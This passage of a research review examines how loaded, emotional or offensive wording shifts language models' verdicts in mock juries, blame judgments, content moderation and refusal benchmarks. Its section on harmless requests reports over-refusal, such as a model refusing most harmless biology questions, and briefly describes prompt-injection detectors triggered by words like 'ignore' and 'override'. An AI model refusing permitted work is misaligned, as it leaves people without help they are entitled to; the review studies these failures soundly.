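| GPT-5 Mini | +0.33 | 14.1% | 9.1% | 76.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.05 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.28 | 11.8% | 14.3% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
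| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

In each of the 20 models, between 68% and 86% of verdicts had the same severity with and without the statement. The average verdict became harsher in 15 models and milder in five. The average changes were small on a 15-point scale, but they combine many verdicts that did not change with some that changed a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts became milder slightly more often than harsher, but its average verdict became harsher because the harsher changes were larger.

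Some of the changes are probably due to chance. Wu's results do not include a noise floor, but chance alone should produce about as many milder verdicts as harsher ones. GPT-5.5's changes were almost evenly split, so chance could explain many of them. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Qwen3, where harsher changes outnumbered milder ones by 19% to 11%.

Wu compares the high share of unchanged verdicts to the way human jurors make up their minds early in a trial. But the models gave the two verdicts in response to separate prompts, so they had no earlier decision to hold on to. Both prompts contained the background and evidence, which were probably enough to settle most verdicts.

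The statements contain claims of fact as well as emotion. In one case, a woman's partner dies of a stab wound after a fight that nobody else saw clearly. She tells the jury about her terror and sorrow, but also says he came at her with a bottle, which supports self-defence. She says she reacted in panic and did not plan to kill him, which more or less admits that she stabbed him.

An admission like this can push verdicts in both directions. Suppose murder scores 14 and manslaughter 9. A juror who suspects the wound was an accident may acquit without the statement but convict of manslaughter with it, which raises severity from 0 to 9. Another juror who would have convicted of murder may now believe the woman panicked and convict of manslaughter instead, which lowers severity from 14 to 9. Both conclusions are reasonable. If a model has more jurors of the first kind, the statement will make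 its average verdict harsher even if the emotion has no effect.

The jurors' written reasons fit this account. A juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 convicted a defendant of bribery partly because of "his own admission", after acquitting the same defendant without the statement. Many jurors played by Grok and some of the GPT models also wrote that a defendant was sorry but had admitted the act. Other jurors complained of inconsistency or a privileged manner. These reasons are only weak evidence of what caused a verdict, because a model can produce a plausible reason for any verdict.

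To look at emotion separately, Wu had the lawyer rate each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional force and for remorse. A third factor, background fit, measured whether the defendant's background was likely to appeal to a juror with that juror's politics. Wu then estimated how much each factor predicted the statement effect:

statement effect = α + β₁ × emotional force + β₂ × remorse + β₃ × background fit.

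Background fit was the most consistent predictor, and jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants whose background matched the jurors' politics. Remorse made no clear difference in half of the models. Having a statement at all made the average verdict harsher in most models, but in a modest majority, more emotional statements went with milder verdicts. The harsher verdicts therefore seem more likely to come from something most statements share, such as an admission, than from emotion.

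That conclusion is tentative, because the lawyer rated the statements as they were, and a moving statement may also contain a better defence. By contrast, in a more complex version of the analysis, emotional force and remorse mostly hurt the defendant separately but helped when they occurred together. The separate coefficients in that version are hard to interpret, because it includes the product of the two ratings, which also rises when either rating does.

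Wu also removed the instruction for jurors to "especially consider" the defendant's speech when there was no speech, so the comparison changes the instructions as well as the evidence. A fairer comparison would give every juror a statement and vary only its tone.

People reacted in a similar way. Twelve Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement. They kept the same severity 70% of the time, chose a harsher verdict 17% of the time and chose a milder one 13% of the time. The average effect was −0.29. The most common reason people gave for becoming harsher was that remorse was evidence of guilt, and a few thought the statement sounded like a performance. More emotional force went with milder verdicts, as in most of the models, while greater remorse went with harsher ones.

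### Narrators who defend or blame themselves

The Reddit posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used are also appeals, because people who ask whether they were wrong usually tell the story from their own side. Besides the small edits and changes of viewpoint described earlier, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash add one of six persuasive cues to each post. Four other models then judged who was at fault. The table shows what each cue added to the story and how often it flipped a verdict.

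| Added sentence | Verdicts flipped | New information |
|---|---|---|
| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% | The narrator has done this before |
| "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% | Other people's opinion |
| "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% | The narrator's opinion |
| "They've done this kind of thing before" | 10.6% | The other person has done this before |
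| "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% | The narrator's opinion |
| "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% | Other people's opinion |

Together, the cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for small edits and an average noise floor of 8.3%. Because the total is only slightly above the noise floor, the direction of the flips is more informative. Cues that counted against the narrator moved 1,931 verdicts from innocence to blame and 601 the other way. Cues meant to help the narrator also moved more verdicts towards blame (1,404) than away from it (938). After small edits, flips in the two directions were roughly balanced.

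Self-justification failed most clearly, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, the narrator's girlfriend, who gets anxiety from caffeine, asks for a cup of Earl Grey. The narrator upsets her by trying to change her mind. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed the narrator, and one called the behaviour "paternalistic".

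The rewrite also removed the narrator's doubt. Gemini had instructions to delete statements such as "Maybe I was wrong" if they contradicted the new sentence, and in another post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". A narrator who regrets an outburst has behaved better than one who does not, so the models may have reacted to the missing regret, the added denial or both. The experiment cannot separate these effects. Adding the denial without deleting anything would be a better test, though some stories would then contradict themselves.

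It can be rational to treat a narrator's self-justification as evidence of fault. Almost anyone might say "I did nothing wrong", so the sentence should carry little weight. But if people who were at fault say it slightly more often than people who were not, it is weak evidence against the speaker. If they are 1.1 times as likely to say it, a 30% chance that the narrator was at fault becomes 32%, which is about the size of the measured change. An admission of fault deserves more weight, because people have less reason to make one falsely. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a reason for suspicion.

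Admitting a pattern is different because it adds a fact. A person who has overreacted many times is more blameworthy than someone who did it once, so a model may be right to change its verdict. The same is true of a pattern in the other person's behaviour, which was the most effective of the cues meant to help the narrator. Neither result shows that emotional or persuasive language influences a model when the facts stay the same.

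Changing the viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts, the largest effect in this study, but much of that may come from the forum's language and the way the question was put, and less from who tells the story. The figure averages two rewrites. One retold the story in the third person and flipped 27.3%. The other kept the narrator's "I" and mainly removed the forum's language, yet still flipped 21.3%. Both rewrites also came with different instructions and different names for the verdicts. In a smaller test that included more cases of shared blame, moving the same instructions to the system prompt flipped 22.5% of verdicts with no change to the story.

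### Why the direction differs

Unpleasant stories made models judge strangers more harshly on Norm Bank, while remorse made acts more acceptable to the models that Saim and Jiang tested. Defendants' statements backfired in most of the simulated juries, and narrators who defended themselves were blamed more. No single explanation fits all of these results.

Unpleasant words may make a negative answer more likely, whatever they describe. This fits the Norm Bank results, where the stories had nothing to do with the acts, and could also explain why tearful statements led to harsher verdicts. But remorse is also unpleasant, and it raised ratings of acceptability. The more emotional statements in JuryBench also tended to do better than the less emotional ones, at least in the simpler analysis.

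Models may instead be drawing conclusions about the speaker. Remorse suggests that the speaker knows right from wrong, while a flat denial suggests that they don't listen. This can explain why remorse helps and self-justification doesn't, but it cannot explain the Norm Bank result, because a drunk man at a station reveals nothing about a stranger's character.

The effect of remorse also depends on what is in dispute. When a text already states that the narrator bought the puppy, remorse can only improve the reader's opinion of the narrator. But when a jury has to decide whether the defendant committed the crime, remorse also suggests that the defendant did it. The same apology can therefore make an act seem less wrong and raise the estimated likelihood that the person did it. Self-blame on Reddit fits this explanation less neatly, since those posts also state what the narrator did. However,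 "I messed up" is an opinion about who was at fault, which is what the models had to decide.

These explanations are hard to compare because the experiments used different models and questions, and the ones on appeals changed the content along with the emotion. An experiment with the brake manager could distinguish between some of the explanations. The manager would either admit leaving the test out on purpose or call it an oversight, and each statement would have a plain version and one that adds "I am in tears as I write this". The model would give the probability that the omission was deliberate and, separately, rate how wrong it was.

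If unpleasant words alone make a model harsher, the tears should raise both answers whether the manager claims an oversight or confesses. If admissions explain the backfiring, the probability should depend on what the manager says and hardly at all on the tears. If the model treats the tears as faked, they should weaken the claim of an oversight more than they weaken the confession, because there is little reason to doubt a manager who confesses.

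## Loaded words in content moderation

The models in the experiments above mostly judged what somebody did, whereas a content moderation system judges what somebody wrote. It takes a text and a policy, the rules about what people may post, and returns a decision or a probability that the text breaks them. For example, Google's moderation model ShieldGemma takes a post and a written rule, and converts its probabilities for the tokens "Yes" and "No" into a score between 0 and 1.

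In content moderation, nobody doubts that the post exists, so the model only has to interpret its words and determine whether the rule covers them. A score of 0.7 is therefore different from a 70% chance that the brake manager hid a test, where the event itself is in doubt.

Content moderation is a good test of whether a model reacts to a word or to how the writer uses it. People use slurs to attack others, but they also quote slurs in complaints, discuss their history and use them affectionately among friends. Most policies forbid only the attack, but a model that just looks for the word will flag all four uses.

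### Slurs that a community has reclaimed

Members of a group sometimes adopt a slur against them as a term of pride or friendship, which linguists call reclaiming it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether moderation systems recognise this, using 100 social media posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed uses.

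The audit covered four moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. It compared them with four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and with Perspective API, an older scoring service that is shutting down. The eight newer systems date from about 2024.

Chance and Chang measured agreement with the community's majority label using Cohen's kappa:

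κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A system that labeled every post reclaimed would be right 59% of the time, but its κ would be 0 because chance agreement would also be 59%. Across all posts, κ ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were right more than 59% of the time, and only with extra definitions in the prompt. The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where almost every κ was negative and the highest was 0.04. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose models.

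WildGuard flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur as harmful. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, so posts are unlike its intended input. LlamaGuard 3's errors are harder to excuse. It often flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word, even though its hate rule covers speech that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which a reclaimed slur does not do.

Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt to the models left this out. Without it, there is more reason to read a slur as an attack.

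A second prompt supplied that assumption along with definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory". It brought GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Google's Gemma 2 closer to the community's labels. In Llama 3 and WildLlama, the other two general-purpose models, most of the changed labels were wrong. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard have fixed policies, so Chance and Chang could not test the definitions on them.

Adding a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate speech rule, stating that reclaimed language does not break the rule, raised the model's F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64. This score combines the share of reclaimed posts the model found with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that were right. The added sentence lowered the model's average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which would let more real abuse through.

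The definitions had a more uniform effect on the models' stated reasons. Without them, models gave different reasons for calling each slur reclaimed, describing the b-word as playful or affectionate and connecting the f-word with identity and relationships. With the definitions, the explanations for all three slurs relied on the prompt's own terms, such as "camaraderie" and "pride". "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

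Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change the reasons models give more than the decisions they make. A definition can list camaraderie as something to look for, but recognising it takes knowledge of how a community talks, which the definition doesn't provide. The comparison is loose because the audit measured reasons by word frequency and decisions by changed labels, which have no common scale.

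### HateCheck in 2021 and 2026

HateCheck, published in 2021, was an early attempt to test this systematically. It contains 3,728 short English texts in 29 categories. Some of the harmless texts share vocabulary with the hateful ones, such as those that quote hate speech to condemn it. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) gave three small models definitions of hate speech that varied in detail and tested them on HateCheck and two other collections of texts. The choice of definition affected performance, but the effect differed between models.

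Recent models do well on HateCheck overall. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran it on four inexpensive models in September 2026, including DeepSeek Flash and Hy4 Preview. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on hateful texts and accuracy on harmless texts, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%.

Some groups seemed to attract more of the remaining false alarms than others, largely because of reclaimed slurs, so this weakness of the 2024 systems persists. All four models also failed on the same texts 9.5 times as often as expected by chance. Many of these texts abuse an individual without attacking a protected group, and the models labelled them as hate speech although HateCheck does not. The models may have reacted to the insults alone or applied a broader definition that many people would accept.

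HateCheck also allows a paired comparison, because 325 of its hateful sentences exist in seven versions that differ only in the group they name. Hy4 Preview missed the versions about women 8.3 percentage points more often than those about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. One such sentence was "I really can't stand women like you." Wang and Song compared the explanations for 30 sentences in which Hy4 missed the version about women. In 22 of them, the model described the version about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but described the same words about another group as an attack on that group.

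Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap, but it did make one model miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition leaves out. A definition seems to change decisions more easily when it specifies which groups are protected than when the model still has to interpret the sentence. The versions differ in their target, not in how harsh their words are, so the gap is not an effect of wording, but it does show that a model can classify the same hostile words differently depending on the target.

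### Alarming words in harmless requests

XSTest, released in 2024, tests whether chatbots refuse harmless requests because of how they sound. One of its 250 safe prompts is "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Others use figures of speech or are about historical events. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes the safe prompts as superficially similar to unsafe ones.

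Whether a model refuses a safe prompt containing an alarming word like "kill" can also depend on the examples it has seen. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), three small models saw examples of refusals to harmful requests before they answered XSTest's safe prompts, which contain such words. They complied with 49% to 58% of the prompts when the examples included an explicit statement of refusal, and with 72% to 81% when the examples gave only the reasons for refusing. With the reasons alone, they still complied with no more than 7% of harmful requests.

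Larger models from 2025 and 2026 usually score well on XSTest but vary widely on OR-Bench, a newer test with harmless requests on sensitive subjects such as violence, deception and self-harm. The table gives some of the scores collected in *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026). The best possible score is 100.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.5 | 65.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.2 | 14.8 |
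| Grok 4.1 | 92.0 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.3 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

The XSTest scores seem to include the test's 200 unsafe prompts, so a model could also lose points by answering one of them. Even so, gpt-oss-120B answers prompts like "kill a Python process" but still refuses most harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Single words now seem to cause fewer refusals than topics do.

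An extreme case from May 2026 also suggests that the topic of a request, rather than particular words, triggers refusals. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the time when asked 12 harmless questions about biological research, five times each. Across the full set of questions, which included riskier ones, it refused 94% to 100% of the time under each of five framings of the request. If particular words had caused the refusals, the framing would probably have mattered more.

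Wording has more effect on the smaller programs that screen text for a chatbot. Many of these look for prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take control of a model. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared such programs on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of these attacks. IBM's Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of prompts with three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from zero to 2.7%, which was only three prompts, and ShieldGemma flagged none.

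In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a defence called StruQ refused about 70% of 61 harmless texts that contained words such as "ignore" or "override", including an instruction on how to ignore spaces when comparing two versions of a file. Another defence, SecAlign, refused only 3% to 7% of such texts on ordinary subjects but 45% to 65% of those about computer security. Its training had included harmless security documents to prevent such mistakes, but SecAlign seems to have learned to react when a suspicious word appears with a suspicious subject.

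The experiment closest to a paired prompt is in *SelfGuard* (2026), which tests detectors of attempts to get round a model's safety rules. *SelfGuard* rewrote 218 harmless questions about images to include alarming expressions. Existing detectors flagged 45% to 82% of the rewritten questions. The paper's new detector flagged 18% of them and 4% of harmless prompts whose text and image matched poorly, so in this detector alarming words caused false alarms more often than a mismatch did.

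### Rules that allow insults

Another way to separate the effect of wording from that of actual violations is to keep the text the same and change the policy. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, gave more than 20 models the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules. The rules for shopping site reviews forbade all insults, while those for a live video game chat forbade insults about gender but allowed most others. Models that follow the rules should flag an ordinary insult on the shopping site but allow it in the chat.

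GPT-4.1's precision, the share of flagged texts that broke the rules, was 72% on the shopping site and 51% in the chat. Dong and colleagues suggest that offensive words lead models to flag texts that the rules permit.

However, precision also falls when fewer texts break the rules. Suppose a model flags 80% of violations and 20% of permitted texts. If 500 of 1,000 texts are violations, it flags 400 of them and 100 permitted texts, a precision of 80%. If looser rules leave only 200 violations, it flags 160 of them and 160 permitted texts, so its precision drops to 50% even though it follows both sets of rules equally well. The share of permitted insults that a model flags would better measure whether it ignores the rules. The benchmark's labels are also imperfect, since three language models produced them and people reviewed texts only when all three disagreed.

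### Hostility in polite language

Models can also miss hostility expressed without hostile words. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) took 4,745 hateful posts, identified the view behind each one, and had a model turn it into a reasonable-sounding argument. For example, the model might write that groups which increase crime harm the community and that a certain group increases crime in the town, leaving the reader to conclude that the group should be expelled.

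Two further versions were less direct. One replaced the group's name with a coded reference, and the other never named the group and was full of disclaimers and insinuations. The table shows how often, on average, 12 moderation systems and language models recognised each version as hateful, and how often human annotators could find the hostile view in a sample.

| Version | Average of 12 systems | GPT-5 mini | Human annotators |
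|---|---|---|---|
| Original hateful post | 76.8% | 91.6% | Not measured |
| Polite argument | 43.5% | 70.4% | 85% |
| Argument with a coded name | 32.9% | 49.4% | 76% |
| Disclaimers and insinuation | 21.2% | 49.8% | 64% |

People also found the hostility harder to see, but the systems' detection rate fell much further. Part of the drop comes from the method, because Su and colleagues accepted only arguments that passed an automatic safety filter. They also did not measure false alarms on this benchmark, so a system that called every text hateful would have scored 100%.

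Su and colleagues then gave three models the unstated step in the argument, such as the claim that the group harms the community. Qwen3-4B's detection rate for the insinuating posts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that models can recognise hate but fail to complete the reasoning. However, the added step is openly hostile, so the model may have reacted to that sentence alone.

These results resemble the effect of euphemism on judgments of harmful business practices, but the polite posts both soften the originals and add claims, such as the one about crime, that the originals may not have made. Whether a missed post is an error also depends on the policy. A moderator whose rules forbid only slurs and threats should let a polite argument through, even if its conclusion is unpleasant.

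### From posts to reports of misconduct

None of these experiments isolates the effect of moral or emotional words in posts that otherwise make the same claims. A direct test could compare two posts about the brake manager, "the manager left the failed test out" and "the manager, a disgusting coward, left the failed test out". A model should flag only the second post under a rule against insults, but it should treat both the same under a rule against false accusations, because they accuse the manager of the same act.

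The example shows why moderation results don't transfer directly to estimates of wrongdoing. In moderation, the words are often the offence, so deleting "a disgusting coward" removes the violation. A complaint to a regulator only describes the offence, so the insult, like "shamefully" in the earlier example, should hardly change the probability that the manager hid the test. Frequently flagging harsh language can therefore be a sign of a good moderator but would be a fault in an investigator.

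The mistakes about context are more likely to carry over to estimates of wrongdoing. A model that refuses to explain how to "kill" a program is reacting to the word regardless of its role in the sentence, and it might also raise its estimate after reading "the auditors found no cover-up". A model that misses hostility in a polite argument might miss fraud in a dry account that never calls it fraud, because both require inferring something the text doesn't state. These are predictions, because the moderation experiments measured flags and refusals and did not test judgments about events outside the text.

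Complaints about verbal harassment combine the two tasks. If an employee quotes a supervisor's slurs as evidence, the complaint contains the offending words. A filter that reacts to the slurs could block the complaint before anyone reads it, much as WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post in the audit by Chance and Chang. Replacing the quotation with "the supervisor used inappropriate language" would get the complaint past the filter but remove the facts an investigator needs to judge what happened.

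## What in a model produces the shift

Wording such as "covered up" could raise a model's estimate of wrongdoing in several ways. The model may have learned that accounts containing such words usually end with someone at fault, or the words may reduce how much evidence it needs to condemn someone. Training on human judgments may have taught it to treat harmful outcomes as deliberate. Its own values may shift the estimate towards whichever answer has better consequences. Researchers have found evidence for each of these causes, but mostly in tasks other than judging misconduct.

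### Words and outcomes that occur together

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. If "covered up" often appears there near words such as "scandal" and "guilty", the model will give "yes" a higher probability as the answer to "Did misconduct occur?" after reading "covered up" than after reading "left out". This can be a sound inference, because people's choice of words carries information. But the association can also affect the answer when the wording has no bearing on the case. Unpleasant words leading to unpleasant answers can't fully explain the shift, as the results on remorse showed.

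In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions in a way that is more abstract than word association. They had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed each story. To find the pattern of activity for an emotion, they averaged the activity over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The pattern for "guilty" made words such as "shame" and "blamed" more likely to come next.

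To check whether these emotion patterns respond to meaning, Sofroniew and colleagues used prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, at doses ranging from safe to dangerous. The patterns changed with the dose. If moral language works the same way, "covered up" affects a model like this one mainly through what it implies, and an equally damning account in plain words should have a similar effect.

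The patterns also influence what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "hostile" pattern while the model processed an activity lowered that activity's rating by 303 points on average. An activity that had won half of its comparisons would win about 15% after such a drop. Adding the "blissful" pattern raised the rating by 212 points, enough to win about 77%. Because the experiment measured preferences between activities, it shows that emotion patterns can change a model's answers, but not that they change its estimates of wrongdoing.

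The patterns alone do not show who feels an emotion. This might be how the story about a drunk man affected models' judgments of strangers, although a model can also work out who did what from the earlier text.

### Stricter or more accurate

If loaded wording leads a model to condemn more people, the model may have become stricter, or it may have become better at telling guilty people from innocent ones. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of guilty people whom a judge condemns, and F the share of innocent people whom the judge condemns. Then

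discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the judge is better at separating the guilty from the innocent. A lower c means the judge condemns people on less evidence. The table applies the formulas to invented figures.

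| Judge | Guilty people condemned | Innocent people condemned | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With neutral wording | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Stricter | 87% | 40% | 1.38 | −0.44 |
| Better at telling cases apart | 83% | 10% | 2.24 | 0.16 |
| Barely affected by the facts | 85% | 75% | 0.36 | −0.86 |

The stricter judge catches 17 more guilty people in every 100 but also condemns 20 more innocent ones. A researcher who tested only guilty managers would miss the second effect and think that the last three judges were all improvements on the first.

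Strictness and discrimination become harder to separate when only some accounts use loaded wording. Suppose a model behaves like the first judge when an account uses "left out" and like the stricter judge when it uses "covered up". If accusers write "covered up" about every guilty manager and no innocent one, the model condemns 87% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent, and its d′ rises to 1.97. If they write it only about innocent managers, the figures are 70% and 40%, and d′ falls to 0.78. The same reaction to a phrase can therefore make a judge more or less accurate, depending on which managers the phrase is used about.

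A model could also show a uniform shift because it treats the wording as evidence, without lowering its standard of proof. If it takes "covered up" as a sign of wrongdoing, Bayes' rule raises the log-odds by the same amount in every case where the phrase appears. The coin-toss test described earlier could distinguish the two explanations, because it should remove any inference from the phrase but could leave a lower standard of proof in place.

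The formulas for d′ and c assume that guilty and innocent cases vary equally in how suspicious they look. If they don't, a change in strictness alone can look like a change in discrimination. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions in 168,000 trials and found that the equivalent assumption failed for all of them. Cacioli also varied temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to test whether it changes only strictness. It changed both strictness and discrimination, so other influences may also change both.

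### What the instructions change

System prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, mostly affect strictness. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The average c was 0.55 under prompts that asked for direct answers and 0.30 under prompts that asked for refusals. A model with a d′ of 2.35 would refuse 73% of unsafe requests (H) and 4% of safe ones (F) at the first value of c, and 81% and 7% at the second.

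All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts. The kind of prompt had a smaller effect on d′, and its direction varied between models. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three recent commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

Strictness also differs between models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studied when models accept or reject proposed actions, found that a model's strictness was consistent across types of question and depended more on the individual model than on its size. But it did not consistently predict the model's strictness on other benchmarks, so a model's caution in approving risky actions may not indicate how readily it would find someone guilty.

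*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested whether the tone of the instructions has a similar effect. Eight judge models rated the relevance of passages to search queries from 0 to 3. The full set had 3,498 query-passage pairs that people had already rated, and the three most expensive models rated 40% of it. The scoring rules stayed the same, but the text around them had five levels of politeness, each with three phrasings. One of the rudest prompts told the model not to waste the user's time with explanations, and one of the politest said the user would be "incredibly grateful".

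Only DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a clear pattern. With neutral instructions, its scores averaged 0.54 points above the human scores. It gave lower scores when the instructions were very rude or very polite, and in both cases its agreement with people rose from a κ of 0.43 to 0.48. Any change that lowered its scores slightly would have brought them closer to the human average, so the higher agreement doesn't mean that it judged better.

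Zhang and Li expressed this idea as a formula. Let Δ be the judge's average score minus the human average under neutral instructions, and D the change in the judge's average caused by the tone. Then

change in distance from the human average = |Δ + D| − |Δ|.

If a judge scores 0.5 too high and a rude prompt lowers its scores by 0.2, the distance shrinks by 0.2 and agreement should improve. If the judge scores 0.5 too low, the same prompt increases the distance by 0.2. Across the seven judges that did not reason before answering, agreement tended to rise when the distance shrank (correlation −0.68), even though Zhang and Li calculated the two from different queries. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether rudeness helps or harms a model's performance.

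Tone had much less effect on rankings. The largest average change in a standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.011. The order of the passages still changed somewhat. In the least stable case, Kendall's τ between the new and neutral rankings was 0.74, which means about one in eight pairs of passages swapped order, ignoring ties.

The rudest prompts also discouraged explanations, so the experiment doesn't isolate tone. It varied the tone of the instructions, which apply to every passage, whereas an accuser's choice of words affects only one account. If "covered up" raises one manager's estimate from 20% to 30%, that manager now ranks above another at 25% whose accuser used plain wording. Zhang and Li's finding about rankings therefore can't be assumed to hold when accounts use loaded wording.

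Evidence on emotion in the case itself is mixed. In *Sparks of Rationality*, disgust seems to have made the model stricter, since its judgments became harsher but still depended on harm. Inducing anger made the same model assign harsher punishments in legal cases. In another task, the model read a detail that invited a stereotype, then judged from balanced evidence whether someone had broken a rule. Neither anger nor sadness reliably made it follow the stereotype more. Emotion seems to have affected the model's harshness more than its use of this kind of detail.

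But strictness cannot explain the cases in which the emotions Saim and Jiang added reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims. Gemma-3-4B, which condemned almost everything after an unpleasant story, was more like the last judge in the table than the stricter one.

### What training on human judgments adds

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. This data can include many examples of moral judgment, so fine-tuning may strengthen the model's association between bad outcomes and fault.

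The best evidence concerns the Knobe effect. In a 2003 study by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, people read about a company chairman whose decision had either a harmful or a helpful side effect. They were more likely to say that he caused the side effect intentionally when it was harmful. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) used the same case to ask GPT-3.5 how much blame or praise the chairman deserved. The model assigned "a lot of blame" for the harmful side effect in every run and "a lot of praise" for the helpful one in 99.2% of runs.

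Misconduct often depends on intent, so a model with this bias could overestimate misconduct. Suppose the brake manager left out the test to meet a deadline. If this endangered drivers, the model might assign a higher probability that the manager intended the side effect than if it saved them money. The difference would be a reaction to the outcome rather than the wording, since the two versions state different facts.

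Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave 80 short cases to open models before and after fine-tuning. Half the cases had harmful side effects and half had helpful ones. In one harmful case, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The models rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10. The table shows the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

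| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the cases and showed a gap of 3.15, so the fine-tuned Gemma models had a stronger bias than people did. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the bias is already present in the training text, and that fine-tuning brings it out by rewarding consistent moral judgments.

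The gaps before fine-tuning may be small because pretrained models are often poor at following instructions. These models' average ratings were between 3.5 and 5.6 for both kinds of side effect, about what a model would produce by writing almost arbitrary numbers. Some of the increase in the gap after fine-tuning may therefore come from the models learning to answer the question at all.

Raimondi and colleagues then looked for the bias inside the models. A model processes text in a series of layers, each passing its result to the next. In the pretrained models, the internal activity was much the same for harmful and helpful cases at every layer, but in the fine-tuned models it differed strongly between the two in the middle and later layers.

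To test whether this difference mattered, they ran each case through both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model. For each layer in turn, they took the pretrained version's internal state after that layer and inserted it into the fine-tuned version, whose remaining layers then produced the rating. Inserting the state at the most effective layer reduced the gap to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9b.

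Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is localized and that they can remove it without retraining. But the state after a layer depends on all the layers before it, so the intervention replaced the whole lower part of the fine-tuned model. The result shows that the upper layers do not create the gap on their own, but the bias could still be spread across several layers. The intervention may also have removed information that the model needs to judge intent. The average score on four general tests fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points, but Mistral-7B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 56% to 46%. A better check would test whether the altered models can still tell a deliberate act from an accident.

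*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) gives pretraining a larger role. It examined 32 cognitive biases by varying the fine-tuning data and the random choices made during training, and concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them. This is compatible with the Knobe results if pretraining supplies the association between harm and intent, and fine-tuning determines how much that association affects the answer.

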